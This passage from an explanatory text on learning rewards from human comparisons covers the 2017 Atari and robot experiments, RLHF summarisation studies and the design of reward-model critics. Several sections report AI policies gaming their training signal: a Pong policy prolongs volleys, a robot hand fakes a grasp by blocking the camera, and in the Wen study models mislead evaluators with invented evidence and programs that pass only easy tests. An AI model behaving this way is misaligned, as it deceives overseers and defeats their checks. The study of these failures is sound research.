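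Atari was harder. The results with simulated labels fell into four groups:

| Games | Result compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| *BeamRider*, *Pong* | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| *Seaquest*, *Qbert* | Close in the end, but slower |
| *Space Invaders*, *Breakout* | Never equal, though play improved substantially |
| *Enduro* | Hard to learn either way |

Human annotators supplied 5,500 comparisons per game. On most games, the resulting policies performed as well as or slightly worse than those trained on the same number of simulated labels, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the shortfall, which the experiment can't separate: contractors made mistakes, different contractors working on the same run applied different standards, or contractors labelled in bursts, which concentrated the labels on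 a narrow range of situations.

The clearest failure was *Qbert*, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, although simulated labels eventually worked. Christiano and colleagues suspect that *Qbert* clips of under two seconds are too confusing for a person to judge. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's blog post about the project, that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as *Qbert* and *Breakout*. For *Breakout* this is harsher than the results in the paper, where policies trained on simulated labels reached a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels.

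In the driving game *Enduro*, a policy trained on human labels beat the same actor-critic algorithm trained on the true reward, and roughly equalled DQN, another standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The game rewards overtaking, but a car that steers at random rarely overtakes, so an ordinary learner gets almost no reward to learn from. The simulated annotator didn't solve this problem, because it could only prefer clips with more reward. The human contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car.

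In both Ant and *Enduro*, people's comparisons added knowledge of how to reach the goal. These results don't show that comparisons generally carry more information than a reward function, since a better-designed reward could have contained the same hints.

People saw very little of what the policies did. An Atari policy trained for 50 million steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second. Each of the 5,500 comparisons showed two clips of 25 steps, so people saw 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the training steps.

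### Behaviours with no reward function

The second set of experiments dealt with goals that had no reward function. In the best known, the one-legged hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat the movement. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy meanwhile trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience, which the computer ran much faster than real time.

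The OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. Their formula multiplies a measure of backward roll by a factor that grows with height and two other quantities. The robot learned to flip, but they judged the result a lot less elegant than the one trained on comparisons. That judgment is their own opinion of two videos, and they did not test it blind.

Two other behaviours were also learned from comparisons. A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons, also in under an hour. With about 1,300 comparisons, an *Enduro* policy learned to stay level with the other cars instead of passing them. It did so for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted the behaviour. Because the game itself rewards passing cars, the policy could only have learned the new goal from the labels.

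### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the algorithm in six *ablations* to find out which ones mattered. They used simulated labels throughout, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. They averaged most results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games.

In the ablation with the most striking result, policies did badly when the simulated annotator compared only clips from the beginning of training. After that, the policies went on learning from a critic that received no new labels. Neither a shortage of labels nor human error explains the result, because the number of labels hardly differed (5,000 instead of 5,500 in Atari) and the simulated annotator made no mistakes.

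In *Pong*, some of these policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept the ball in play indefinitely, repeating the same sequence of strokes.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the situations a policy encounters change as it learns, so a critic trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy at first moves its paddle at random, so the early clips presumably contain many lost points and few won ones. Suppose the critic learns to subtract 1 for every point lost but gives nothing for a point won. A game that the policy wins by 21 points to 5 then scores −5, while an endless volley scores 0. Under the true reward, the win is worth 16 and the volley 0. Training on this critic therefore favours the volley, and further training makes the policy better at prolonging it.

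In the DeepMind post, Leike and colleagues emphasise a different error. Once labelling stops, the policy keeps reaching situations that nobody has judged, so the critic has to extrapolate, and training steers the policy towards situations where the critic's estimate is too high. On this account the critic overrates the volley, whereas on the first it underrates the win. The two errors could easily occur together, and new comparisons would correct either one. An annotator who saw a volley next to a winning shot would choose the shot, and training would then raise the critic's score for it. This only works if the policy still wins a point occasionally, which is a reason to keep labelling throughout training rather than wait until the bad habit has formed.

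Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in general, people need to give feedback throughout reinforcement learning. The policies in their experiments began with random behaviour, so their later behaviour differed greatly from the clips in the first batch. Stopping feedback after that batch may do less damage to a policy that starts out competent, such as a language model that already writes passable letters.

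**Random pairs.** In another ablation, the program picked pairs at random instead of by disagreement, which worked better on some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call disagreement among three critics a crude approximation to the expected value of the answer, which they would have preferred to measure. Wilson and colleagues had also found that the benefit of choosing queries varied from task to task. On the hill-climbing car, their best selection method learned as much from 50 comparisons as random choice did from more than 500, because random pairs tended to look alike. On a bicycle-balancing task and a swinging robot, it was only slightly better than random choice.

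The third ablation replaced the ensemble with a single critic. Selecting pairs by disagreement requires more than one critic, so this version chose its pairs at random. Because it changed two things at once, the fair comparison is with the random-pairs version, which kept all three critics.

**No penalty on large parameters.** Here the researchers removed the penalty and relied on *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, to prevent overfitting. They had adopted the penalty and the ensemble because early experiments suggested that both helped. They show learning curves with each removed but draw no conclusion about either in their discussion.

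**Single frames.** For the robots only, the annotator compared single frames instead of clips. Policies did much worse with the same number of labels, and matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. A longer clip gives the critic more information per comparison but less per frame. Very short clips all take about the same time to judge, because people need some time just to understand what they are looking at. Beyond a certain length, judging time grows in proportion to clip length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips past that point.

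**Scores instead of comparisons.** In the last ablation, the simulated annotator gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the critic learned to predict that number. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact score contains strictly more information than a choice. This is probably because rewards there vary widely in scale, which makes the numbers hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. In Atari, the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, which removed the problem of scale, and neither method was consistently better.

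### What the labels cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours of work, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, or roughly 0.7 cents per label. A day of training on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card cost about $25. They argued that further savings on labels were already starting to matter less, since computing cost nearly as much. Halving the number of labels would have saved only $18 of the $61 total.

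The estimate uses the minimum wage, not the contractors' actual pay, and leaves out the time researchers spent writing instructions, recruiting people and repeating failed runs. Leike and colleagues were less satisfied, and wrote that the number of pairs per task, several hundred to several thousand, would have to fall before the method could be applied to real-world problems. If each comparison took ten minutes instead of a few seconds, as it might with two long reports, 5,000 of them would take more than 800 hours and cost about $6,000 at the same wage.

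### How far the results go

Each curve for human labels comes from a single run, while the curves for simulated labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on the Atari games. Results from training on a learned reward varied a good deal between runs, so small differences between human and simulated labels are weak evidence. Even the failure on *Qbert* might not recur in every run. Progress on the hopper task was irregular because one contractor departed from the schedule.

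One of the researchers labelled two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short, and the researchers also supplied all the labels for the backflip and the other new behaviours. Someone who knows how the critic learns may choose differently from a contractor, for instance by favouring the first hint of a rotation.

The contractors' instructions nearly stated the true reward. For *Pong*, the instructions described getting the ball past the opponent's paddle as good and letting it past the player's own as bad. The experiments therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already put into words. They don't test whether annotators with vague or differing standards would produce a usable critic.

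In an OpenAI experiment, a robot hand moved between an object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. Once the researchers noticed this, they drew thick white lines in the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

The main experiments had a known reward function, so the researchers could measure the results and would have detected any policy that pleased its annotators without playing well. The backflip, the one-legged run and the level driving had no such check. The only evidence for them is videos and the opinion of the researchers who had supplied the labels.

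## Whether a loop of comparisons can replace gold references

Many language tasks, like the 2017 backflip, have no reward function to check the results against. Human-written references are expensive, as Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, point out, and for tasks such as replying in a dialogue it is not obvious how to write them. The argument that comparisons can do the job instead rests on four premises:

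1. People can recognise the better of two outputs even when they could not have produced it.
2. Comparisons between the policy's current outputs show which way to improve.
3. The critic's scores hold for outputs that nobody has compared.
4. Where the critic is wrong, new comparisons correct it.

The policy can become better than any reference people could have supplied if all four conditions hold, because it isn't trained to match a reference. If any condition fails, the critic's scores can keep rising after the outputs stop improving.

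### Summaries that people preferred to the references

The best-known test of the whole argument used posts from Reddit, where people often add a short summary to long posts, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). These summaries served as the references. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained language models to imitate the summaries, then used those models as the starting policies in an annotation loop with about 65,000 comparisons between summaries.

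Annotators preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained to imitate the references. A policy with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, partly because its summaries were longer, but annotators still preferred them about 65% of the time after a correction for length. When annotators rated summaries individually on a seven-point scale, 45% of this policy's summaries scored 7, compared with 23% of the references.

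However, the references were not very good. Reddit users wrote them for other Reddit users, while the annotators judged how well a summary would serve someone who could not read the post. A second dataset, of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, had worse problems. Annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. This surprised Stiennon and colleagues, so they checked 143 of the judgements themselves. In 20 of them, the annotator had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. These references were probably "highlights" from the news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

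Beating a reference of this kind is a modest achievement, though it also shows that calling a reference "gold" doesn't guarantee its quality. The study doesn't compare its method with the obvious alternative of paying the same annotators to write good summaries and training on those. Stiennon and colleagues say this would have cost too much, but their own labelling took thousands of hours, so the results don't show that an hour of comparing summaries is more useful than an hour of writing them.

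The loop also still used references. The policies were first trained to imitate the reference summaries from Reddit, and in about 44% of the comparisons used to train the final critics, one of the two summaries was a reference. After the initial imitation, though, the policies no longer had to match the references.

### Overlap with a reference, as a measure and as a target

The usual way to score a summary against a reference is *ROUGE*, which measures how many words and word sequences the two share. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often ROUGE and an annotator picked the same summary out of two written by the same model:

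| Model that wrote both summaries | ROUGE | Larger critic | Another annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Imitator, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Policy trained on comparisons, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 62.3% | 60.4% |

ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57% of the time on the imitators' summaries but only about 50% of the time, or at chance, on the trained policy's. Part of this drop isn't due to ROUGE, since annotators also agreed less with each other on the trained policy's summaries, presumably because the differences between them were smaller. But the critic still predicted annotators' choices on these summaries better than chance.

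They also tried ROUGE as a target. For each post they sampled up to 2,048 summaries from the smaller imitator and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, then did the same with the critics' scores. As the number of samples grew, quality under ROUGE peaked sooner than under any of the critics, and at a much lower level. This is a damaging result for ROUGE, because it is calculated from the post's reference, the supposed right answer, which the critics never saw.

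The result is stronger evidence against word overlap than against references in general. ROUGE, which measures word overlap, barely changes when a summary's sentences are shuffled into an order that makes no sense. A program that checks whether a refund is £14.50 also relies on a reference, but it doesn't have this weakness.

### Which way a comparison points

Comparisons can be enough to train a model toward a simple goal. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), annotators read an excerpt from a novel and picked the most positive and happy of four continuations. Annotators preferred a policy trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model 88% of the time. They preferred it 77% of the time to a policy trained on the scores of a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Collecting 20,000 choices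 instead of 5,000 made no clear difference.

A comparison only selects among outputs the policy already produces. If a customer with a late parcel has sent two unanswered emails and both draft replies ignore them, choosing between the drafts doesn't teach the policy to mention them. The policy can learn this from comparisons only once a draft mentions the emails by chance.

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tried to avoid that wait. Their annotators compared two long responses and also marked the passages they disliked, with reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers paired each new version, as the better output, with the one before it. Comparing and marking together took only 9% longer than comparing alone (455 seconds per pair instead of 419), because annotators spent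 most of their time reading.

In a final round of human judgements, the policy trained on the rewrites had an Elo rating of 1634, the policy trained on plain comparisons had 1465, and the original model had 1383. The 169-point gap between the two trained policies corresponds to the higher-rated one winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons. The size of this gap is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 4 to 247 points. The study also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters, and 277 annotated responses. These results suggest that plain comparisons can improve a model but use annotators' reading time inefficiently.

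### Pairs that nobody has judged

The critic is useful only if its scores carry over to new outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained theirs only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. The larger critic agreed with annotators 66.5% of the time, almost as often as annotators agreed with each other (66.9%). The critic's result is less impressive than it looks, because always choosing the longer summary would have agreed with annotators 62.4% of the time.

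Small edits give better evidence. When annotators made minimal changes to improve existing summaries, the larger critic preferred the improved version about 83% of the time, close to the rate for a separate group of people. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person left or apologised, the critic picked the original about 97% of the time, which word overlap could hardly explain.

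The same tests showed that the critics had some odd preferences. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the larger critic preferred the edit less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about 76% of the time. The larger critic preferred a post's title to the same title written twice only 58% of the time. The smaller critic had learned that Reddit posts tend to ask for advice. Even on a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters don't ask for advice, it usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added to the end.

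The critic's mistakes matter most in training, because the policy moves towards whatever the critic scores highly. When the researchers optimized policies too heavily against an earlier critic, its scores became negatively correlated with annotators' preferences.

### What new comparisons correct

The fourth premise is the remedy for such mistakes, and the *Pong* policies that never learned to win points after labelling stopped support it. Ziegler and colleagues found some support in language tasks too. They trained summarising policies on 60,000 human labels, collected either all at the start or throughout training. Annotators preferred the policy whose labels were collected throughout 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. On the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, the timing made no difference. They warn that training runs vary a lot and that they could not afford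 to repeat them with people.

Yet this experiment also produced the clearest failure of repeated labelling. The policies were trained on comparisons alone, without the reference summaries, and mostly learned to copy. They lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Annotators still preferred their summaries to the references 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news, and slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the first three sentences of the source.

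The one merit of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit ones and 29 of the news ones made only statements the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that imitated the references. Copying was consistent with the annotators' instructions, which required them to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying.

But accuracy doesn't explain why annotators rated the human references so low. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that annotators were using copying as a shortcut, since it takes seconds to see that a sentence comes from the article and much longer to check a paraphrase. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, annotators matched the researchers' choice 46% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance and about 60% agreement among the researchers.

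The researchers refitted the critic 19 times during training, but the annotators' preference for copying was a systematic error that recurred in every batch of labels. New comparisons can bring the critic closer to the annotators' judgments, but they can't correct those judgments when they differ from what the researchers want.

Changing how people made the comparisons did help. In the later Reddit study, Stiennon and colleagues trained annotators on examples, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Before seeing each post, annotators also had to write down what they thought its summary meant, which revealed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. On a sample of choices between two summaries, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The larger policy copied slightly less from the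 posts than the imitation-trained model it started from.

Better labelling may not fully explain the improvement. The later policies were first trained to imitate the references, and in the earlier study that training alone had cut whole-sentence copying to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. The references may therefore have helped the later policies avoid copying, which the comparisons would have rewarded.

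### When flaws are hard to see

Copied sentences are easy to spot for anyone who looks. The premise that people recognise better work is less likely to hold when the flaw takes effort to find, as in a wrong answer supported by a plausible argument.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks with known answers to compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. People then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned a bonus for judging correctly. They could run the programs and write their own tests.

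For the passage questions, the researchers trained policies on two critics, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to fit a critic, so they instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests.

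| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, critic fitted to judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, critic fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. With the first critic, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing at random. They were making an effort, since they used the full three minutes on the answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

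The trained models defended their wrong answers better. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and its arguments could switch from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the made-up statistics looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so people resorted to running tests. One such program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

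The experiment does not show that people are unable to recognise correct answers. The gold answers to the passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People in the experiment also judged whether a single output was right, and seeing two rival arguments side by side might have helped them. But the people whose judgements trained the first critic had no time limit either, and the policy trained on that critic still became more misleading. Giving annotators more time may not be enough if the critic learns only part of what they notice.

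In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to simulate annotators who are often wrong. A small model wrote flawed example answers to school maths problems, database queries or general instructions. A larger model learned from these examples, and the small model then compared the larger one's outputs. The researchers trained the larger model on these comparisons with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which does not use a separate critic.

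After imitation, the larger model was surprisingly more accurate than the examples it had copied. Several rounds of fresh comparisons then brought little or no improvement. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which let the policy exploit the small model's mistakes when it was weak and kept the policy too close to its flawed starting point when it was strong.

Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to improve the reference examples, not as a substitute for them. They split the examples in half, train one model on each half, and have each model write new answers for the half it hasn't seen. The annotator compares each old answer with the new one, and the new answer replaces the old one if it wins, up to 15% of the set per round. A fresh model then learns from the repaired set. This method beat DPO in all four simulated settings. Swapping in new answers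 without comparisons made performance worse, so even unreliable comparisons helped.

A smaller test with people supports the original premise. Workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to an instruction and 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine-learning method), described a forest that is missing from maps. Another worker compared this with a model's correct explanation and picked the model's. Refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds, and the results most resembled the simulations in which the examples were poor but the comparisons were reliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that comparing stayed fairly easy under time pressure, at least for everyday instructions. They did not test a loop with a separate critic, and bad comparisons may harm such a loop more or less than they harm DPO.

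### A training target without an independent check

A critic is a *reference-free metric* because it scores a draft without a reference. In *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue that such a metric is equivalent to evaluating one text-generating model with another. They argue that it is therefore biased towards models similar to its own and can give lower scores to better text, including text written by people. A system can also search for the output that scores highest. They recommend using these metrics to diagnose how a model behaves, not to measure progress on tasks such as translation.

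A critic fitted to human comparisons has information that a purely automatic metric lacks, so the bias towards similar models may be weaker. It may not vanish, because Stiennon and colleagues built both their critics and their policies from the same imitation-trained models. The point about searching for high scores applies in full, because the policy trains by searching for outputs that the critic scores highly. The same critic can work well as a training target and still be a bad test, because training requires a score that is easy to optimise, which is a fault in a test.

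Asking the annotators to evaluate the policy helps only in part. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it, since a high score shows only that the policy fits their habits, not that those habits are sound. Having a developer read a few outputs is no more reliable if the flaws are hard to see. Comparisons can therefore replace references as the training target, but they can't also provide independent evidence that the policy has improved.

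Where a correct answer exists, training on it directly avoids much of the trouble. When Wen and colleagues repeated their training with true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Ye and colleagues found much the same contrast on the maths problems in 2025. DPO stalled when the small model chose between answers, but improved the same flawed starting model when a program chose by checking the answers against the solutions. Because the method and the form of the feedback were identical, the gain came from checking the answers.

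An automatic check must be thorough to deserve this trust. In the programming experiment, the policy learned to pass the two easiest tests without writing correct programs. At the complaints desk, a program could reject any draft with the wrong refund or delivery date before staff see it, and comparisons could settle tone, length and what to apologise for.

For the parts that no program can check, the desk could set aside a few hundred complaints, have experienced staff investigate each one for as long as it takes, and never train on the results. A few hundred complaints are far too few to teach a policy much, but they may be enough to test one, since Wen and colleagues needed only 250 questions per task to find that approval had risen without a rise in correctness.

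## How small a critic can be

The critic scores every draft the policy generates during training, possibly millions, so the compute needed for each score adds up. In the 2017 robot tasks, two layers of 64 units were enough because the simulator represented each moment as a short list of numbers. A critic for complaint replies has to process language before it can score a reply, and almost all of its parameters are used for that.

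A language model turns a text into numbers, layer after layer. The numbers from the last layer are the text's *embedding*, also called its features. A critic adds a *head*, which turns the embedding into a score. Critics differ in how much of the model and head engineers train on comparisons, and in whether the model writes anything before it scores.

### Five designs and their running costs

The critic with the fewest trained parameters is a head on a *frozen* language model, whose own parameters stay fixed. The head may be a weighted sum of the model's features or a small neural network, and engineers can fit it with the usual Bradley–Terry loss. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a network with 256 hidden units on embeddings of 2,048 numbers, which has fewer than 600,000 parameters.

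In a *fine-tuned* critic, training changes the language model as well as the head, so the features come to reflect what annotators care about. The language model can be small (a few hundred million to a few billion parameters) or full-size (8 billion, 70 billion or more).

An LLM judge needs instructions but no training, so human labels serve only as examples in the prompt or as a check on the judge. The fifth design writes an assessment of a draft, then scores the draft and assessment together.

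By a common rule of thumb, a language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. If a complaint and one draft come to 500 tokens, the costs are roughly these:

| Design | Part trained | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Head, embedding already available | Head | 1 million |
| Head, plus a 2-billion-parameter model to make the embedding | Head | 2 trillion |
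| Small fine-tuned critic, 0.6 billion parameters | Model and head | 0.6 trillion |
| Full-size critic, 8 billion | Model and head | 8 trillion |
| Full-size critic, 70 billion | Model and head | 70 trillion |
| LLM judge, 70 billion, reading 1,000 tokens | Nothing | 140 trillion per comparison |
| Critic that writes a 200-token assessment, 70 billion | Model and head | 98 trillion |
| The same critic averaging 32 assessments | Model and head | 970 trillion |

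Writing is slower than these counts suggest, because a model reads a whole draft at once but writes one token after another.

The first two rows differ by a factor of more than a million, so a head takes little compute only if something else has already produced the embedding. Sun and colleagues point out that a policy produces embeddings as it generates text. In their experiments, though, the language model Gemma-2B produced the embeddings even for responses that larger models had generated, which takes an extra pass. They estimate that scoring 6 million responses with a fine-tuned critic of 2 billion parameters can take over 100 hours on an older graphics card (a Tesla V100), or about 0.06 seconds each. A head scores a million stored embeddings in about a minute.

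### Training only the head

Sun and colleagues compared such heads with fine-tuned critics on two public sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness, using a larger reward model as the annotator. They varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%.

Training a head on 10,000 comparisons and evaluating it took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. The same work took about 15 minutes on a graphics card for a fine-tuned critic built on GPT-2, an early and small language model, and 79 minutes for one built on Gemma-2B.

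The heads beat the GPT-2 critic in every setting, although the GPT-2 critic had far more trainable parameters. Feature quality evidently mattered more than the number of trainable parameters. The heads matched the fine-tuned Gemma-2B critic on harmlessness. They also did as well or better when labels were few or very noisy, perhaps because a small head has less capacity to memorise mistakes. On helpfulness, the fine-tuned critic gained more from extra and cleaner labels and overtook the heads.

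Gemma's features come from training to predict text, and the head can't recover anything they leave out, however many comparisons it gets. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that training the whole network has won out in most areas of machine learning, and that cheaper computing may remove the reason to avoid it. Their annotator was also a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well frozen features capture what people prefer.

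### Accuracy against size

Isolating the effect of a critic's size requires keeping the data and training method the same. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, where they train Bradley–Terry critics with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on the same 26 million comparisons. One of their tests is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). On most of its 1,865 prompts, a critic has to score the one acceptable response above three others, so guessing gets 25%. The "ties" prompts have several right answers, as in "Name a colour of the rainbow", and a good critic scores all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring any.

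Another test, from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), measures how often a critic agrees with people's choices between two responses. Random guessing gets 50%.

| Critic | RewardBench 2 | Factuality part | Ties part | Safety part | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 61.3 | 58.2 | 34.0 | 84.4 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 68.3 | 65.8 | 48.7 | 89.1 | 67.6 |
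| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 92.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.2 | 79.8 | 72.9 | 94.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 96.7 | 77.3 |
| INF-ORM, an earlier critic, 70 billion | 76.5 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 96.4 | 64.2 |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 critics, the factuality score rises by 22 points and the ties score by 39, but agreement with people rises by only 5. Agreement, in the last column, is the most relevant measure for a model that stands in for annotators. The smallest critic scores slightly higher on it than a critic more than a hundred times its size, and close to GPT-4o, which scored 67.7 as a judge. The factuality scores are a reason for caution, because people in a hurry often approve wrong answers, so a critic can agree with them fairly well and still be poor at spotting errors.

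A critic's performance also depends on which language model it is built on. The two critics with 8 billion parameters were trained on the same data, but the one built on Llama scored 6 points higher on RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues found that, in mathematics, critics built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat critics built on Llama models with 70 billion.

General-purpose LLM judges do well on the same benchmark, but not clearly well enough to justify their cost. In Malik and colleagues' 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5 and Claude Opus 4 scored 76.5, about the same as the Qwen3 critics with 8 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. Newer judges would probably score higher. Gemini's clearest advantage was in mathematics, where it scored 89.8 and the best small critic scored 77.6.

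Liu and colleagues trained their small critics on 26 million comparisons, which language models and earlier critics had filtered from 40 million in public datasets. People had not labelled most of the 40 million. The full 26 million were probably more than necessary, since in a preliminary run a critic with 8 billion parameters outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter critic after training on about 290,000 comparisons. Adding 12 million comparisons without filtering them did not improve on the critic they started from.

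In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues found that comparisons checked by people improved a critic more when the checkers had more information. The critic's average score started at 71.0. Adding the checked comparisons raised it to 71.4 when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response to that prompt should contain, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1. A complaints desk may therefore gain more from giving its staff the order history than from buying a larger critic.

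### Copying a judge instead of people

Another way to get a small critic is to train it on the answers of a large judge. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, break a reference answer into points and have GPT-4o decide whether a response covers each point fully, partly or not at all. This takes many calls to GPT-4o, so they trained four smaller models to make the same decisions:

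| Model | Same decision as GPT-4o | Rank correlation with the test rankings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.0% | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 62.1% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 64.4% | 0.46 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.4% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o itself | | 0.47 |

BERT, an older language model designed to read text but not write it, did little better than guessing among the three options. Increasing model size beyond half a billion parameters produced closer copies of GPT-4o's decisions but didn't improve how well the models ranked the responses. Yu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's decisions contain errors or biases, which a closer copy also reproduces.

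The experiment shows that half a billion parameters can be enough for a narrow question such as "does this reply mention the refund?", when the input includes the question and the point to look for. It provides little evidence about human preferences, because GPT-4o produced both the training labels and the test rankings, so the test measures only agreement with GPT-4o. The method also starts from a reference answer, which many tasks lack.

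### Writing an assessment before scoring

A standard critic must score a reply in a single pass through the network. A critic that first writes an assessment, such as "the reply apologises but never says when the parcel will arrive", can use it when scoring. Good written assessments to learn from are hard to find, since annotators usually record only which reply they prefer.

In *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) present Critic-RM, a method that gets the assessments from the model it is training. The model writes ten assessments of each response in a comparison, each with a mark from 1 to 10. The researchers keep the comparison only if the response that annotators preferred has the higher average mark. The model then either ranks its assessments and keeps the best two, or merges them into summaries. In the first pass through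 the data, the model trains only on writing assessments. In the second, training shifts gradually to predicting the annotators' choices. Prediction comes later because a critic tends to overfit when trained repeatedly on the same comparisons, while its writing improves with more training.

The ranking version of Critic-RM scored 90.5 on the first version of RewardBench, where a critic chooses between two responses. A standard critic trained on the same comparisons scored 86.4, and the same language model used as an untrained judge scored 84.0. More than half of the gain over the standard critic came from safety prompts, and the score on ordinary chat fell from 98.3 to 97.5. Averaging 32 assessments raised the overall score only to 91.0 and took about ten times as much computing, by the estimate above.

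The stronger argument for the method is that it saves labels. Critic-RM surpassed the standard critic with 10% of the comparisons. Paying for the extra writing could make sense if staff time is expensive and there are few drafts to score.

It is unclear whether this method would help a small critic. Yu, Chen and colleagues used only one language model, with 70 billion parameters, and note that the method requires some ability to write useful assessments. Results that Liu and colleagues list for J1, a judge trained to reason in writing, also suggest that a small critic may struggle. On questions with a correct answer, J1 scored 72.9 with 70 billion parameters but only 59.2 with 8 billion.

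### Does a more accurate critic train a better policy?

The benchmarks above measure *accuracy*, the share of cases in which a critic ranks responses correctly. Engineers usually want a critic for training a policy, and a more accurate critic may not train a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the top critics of 2024, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

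Malik and colleagues tested the assumption for two uses of a critic. The first was choosing the best of 16 responses to each prompt, with no further training. Across 113 critics, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the chosen responses.

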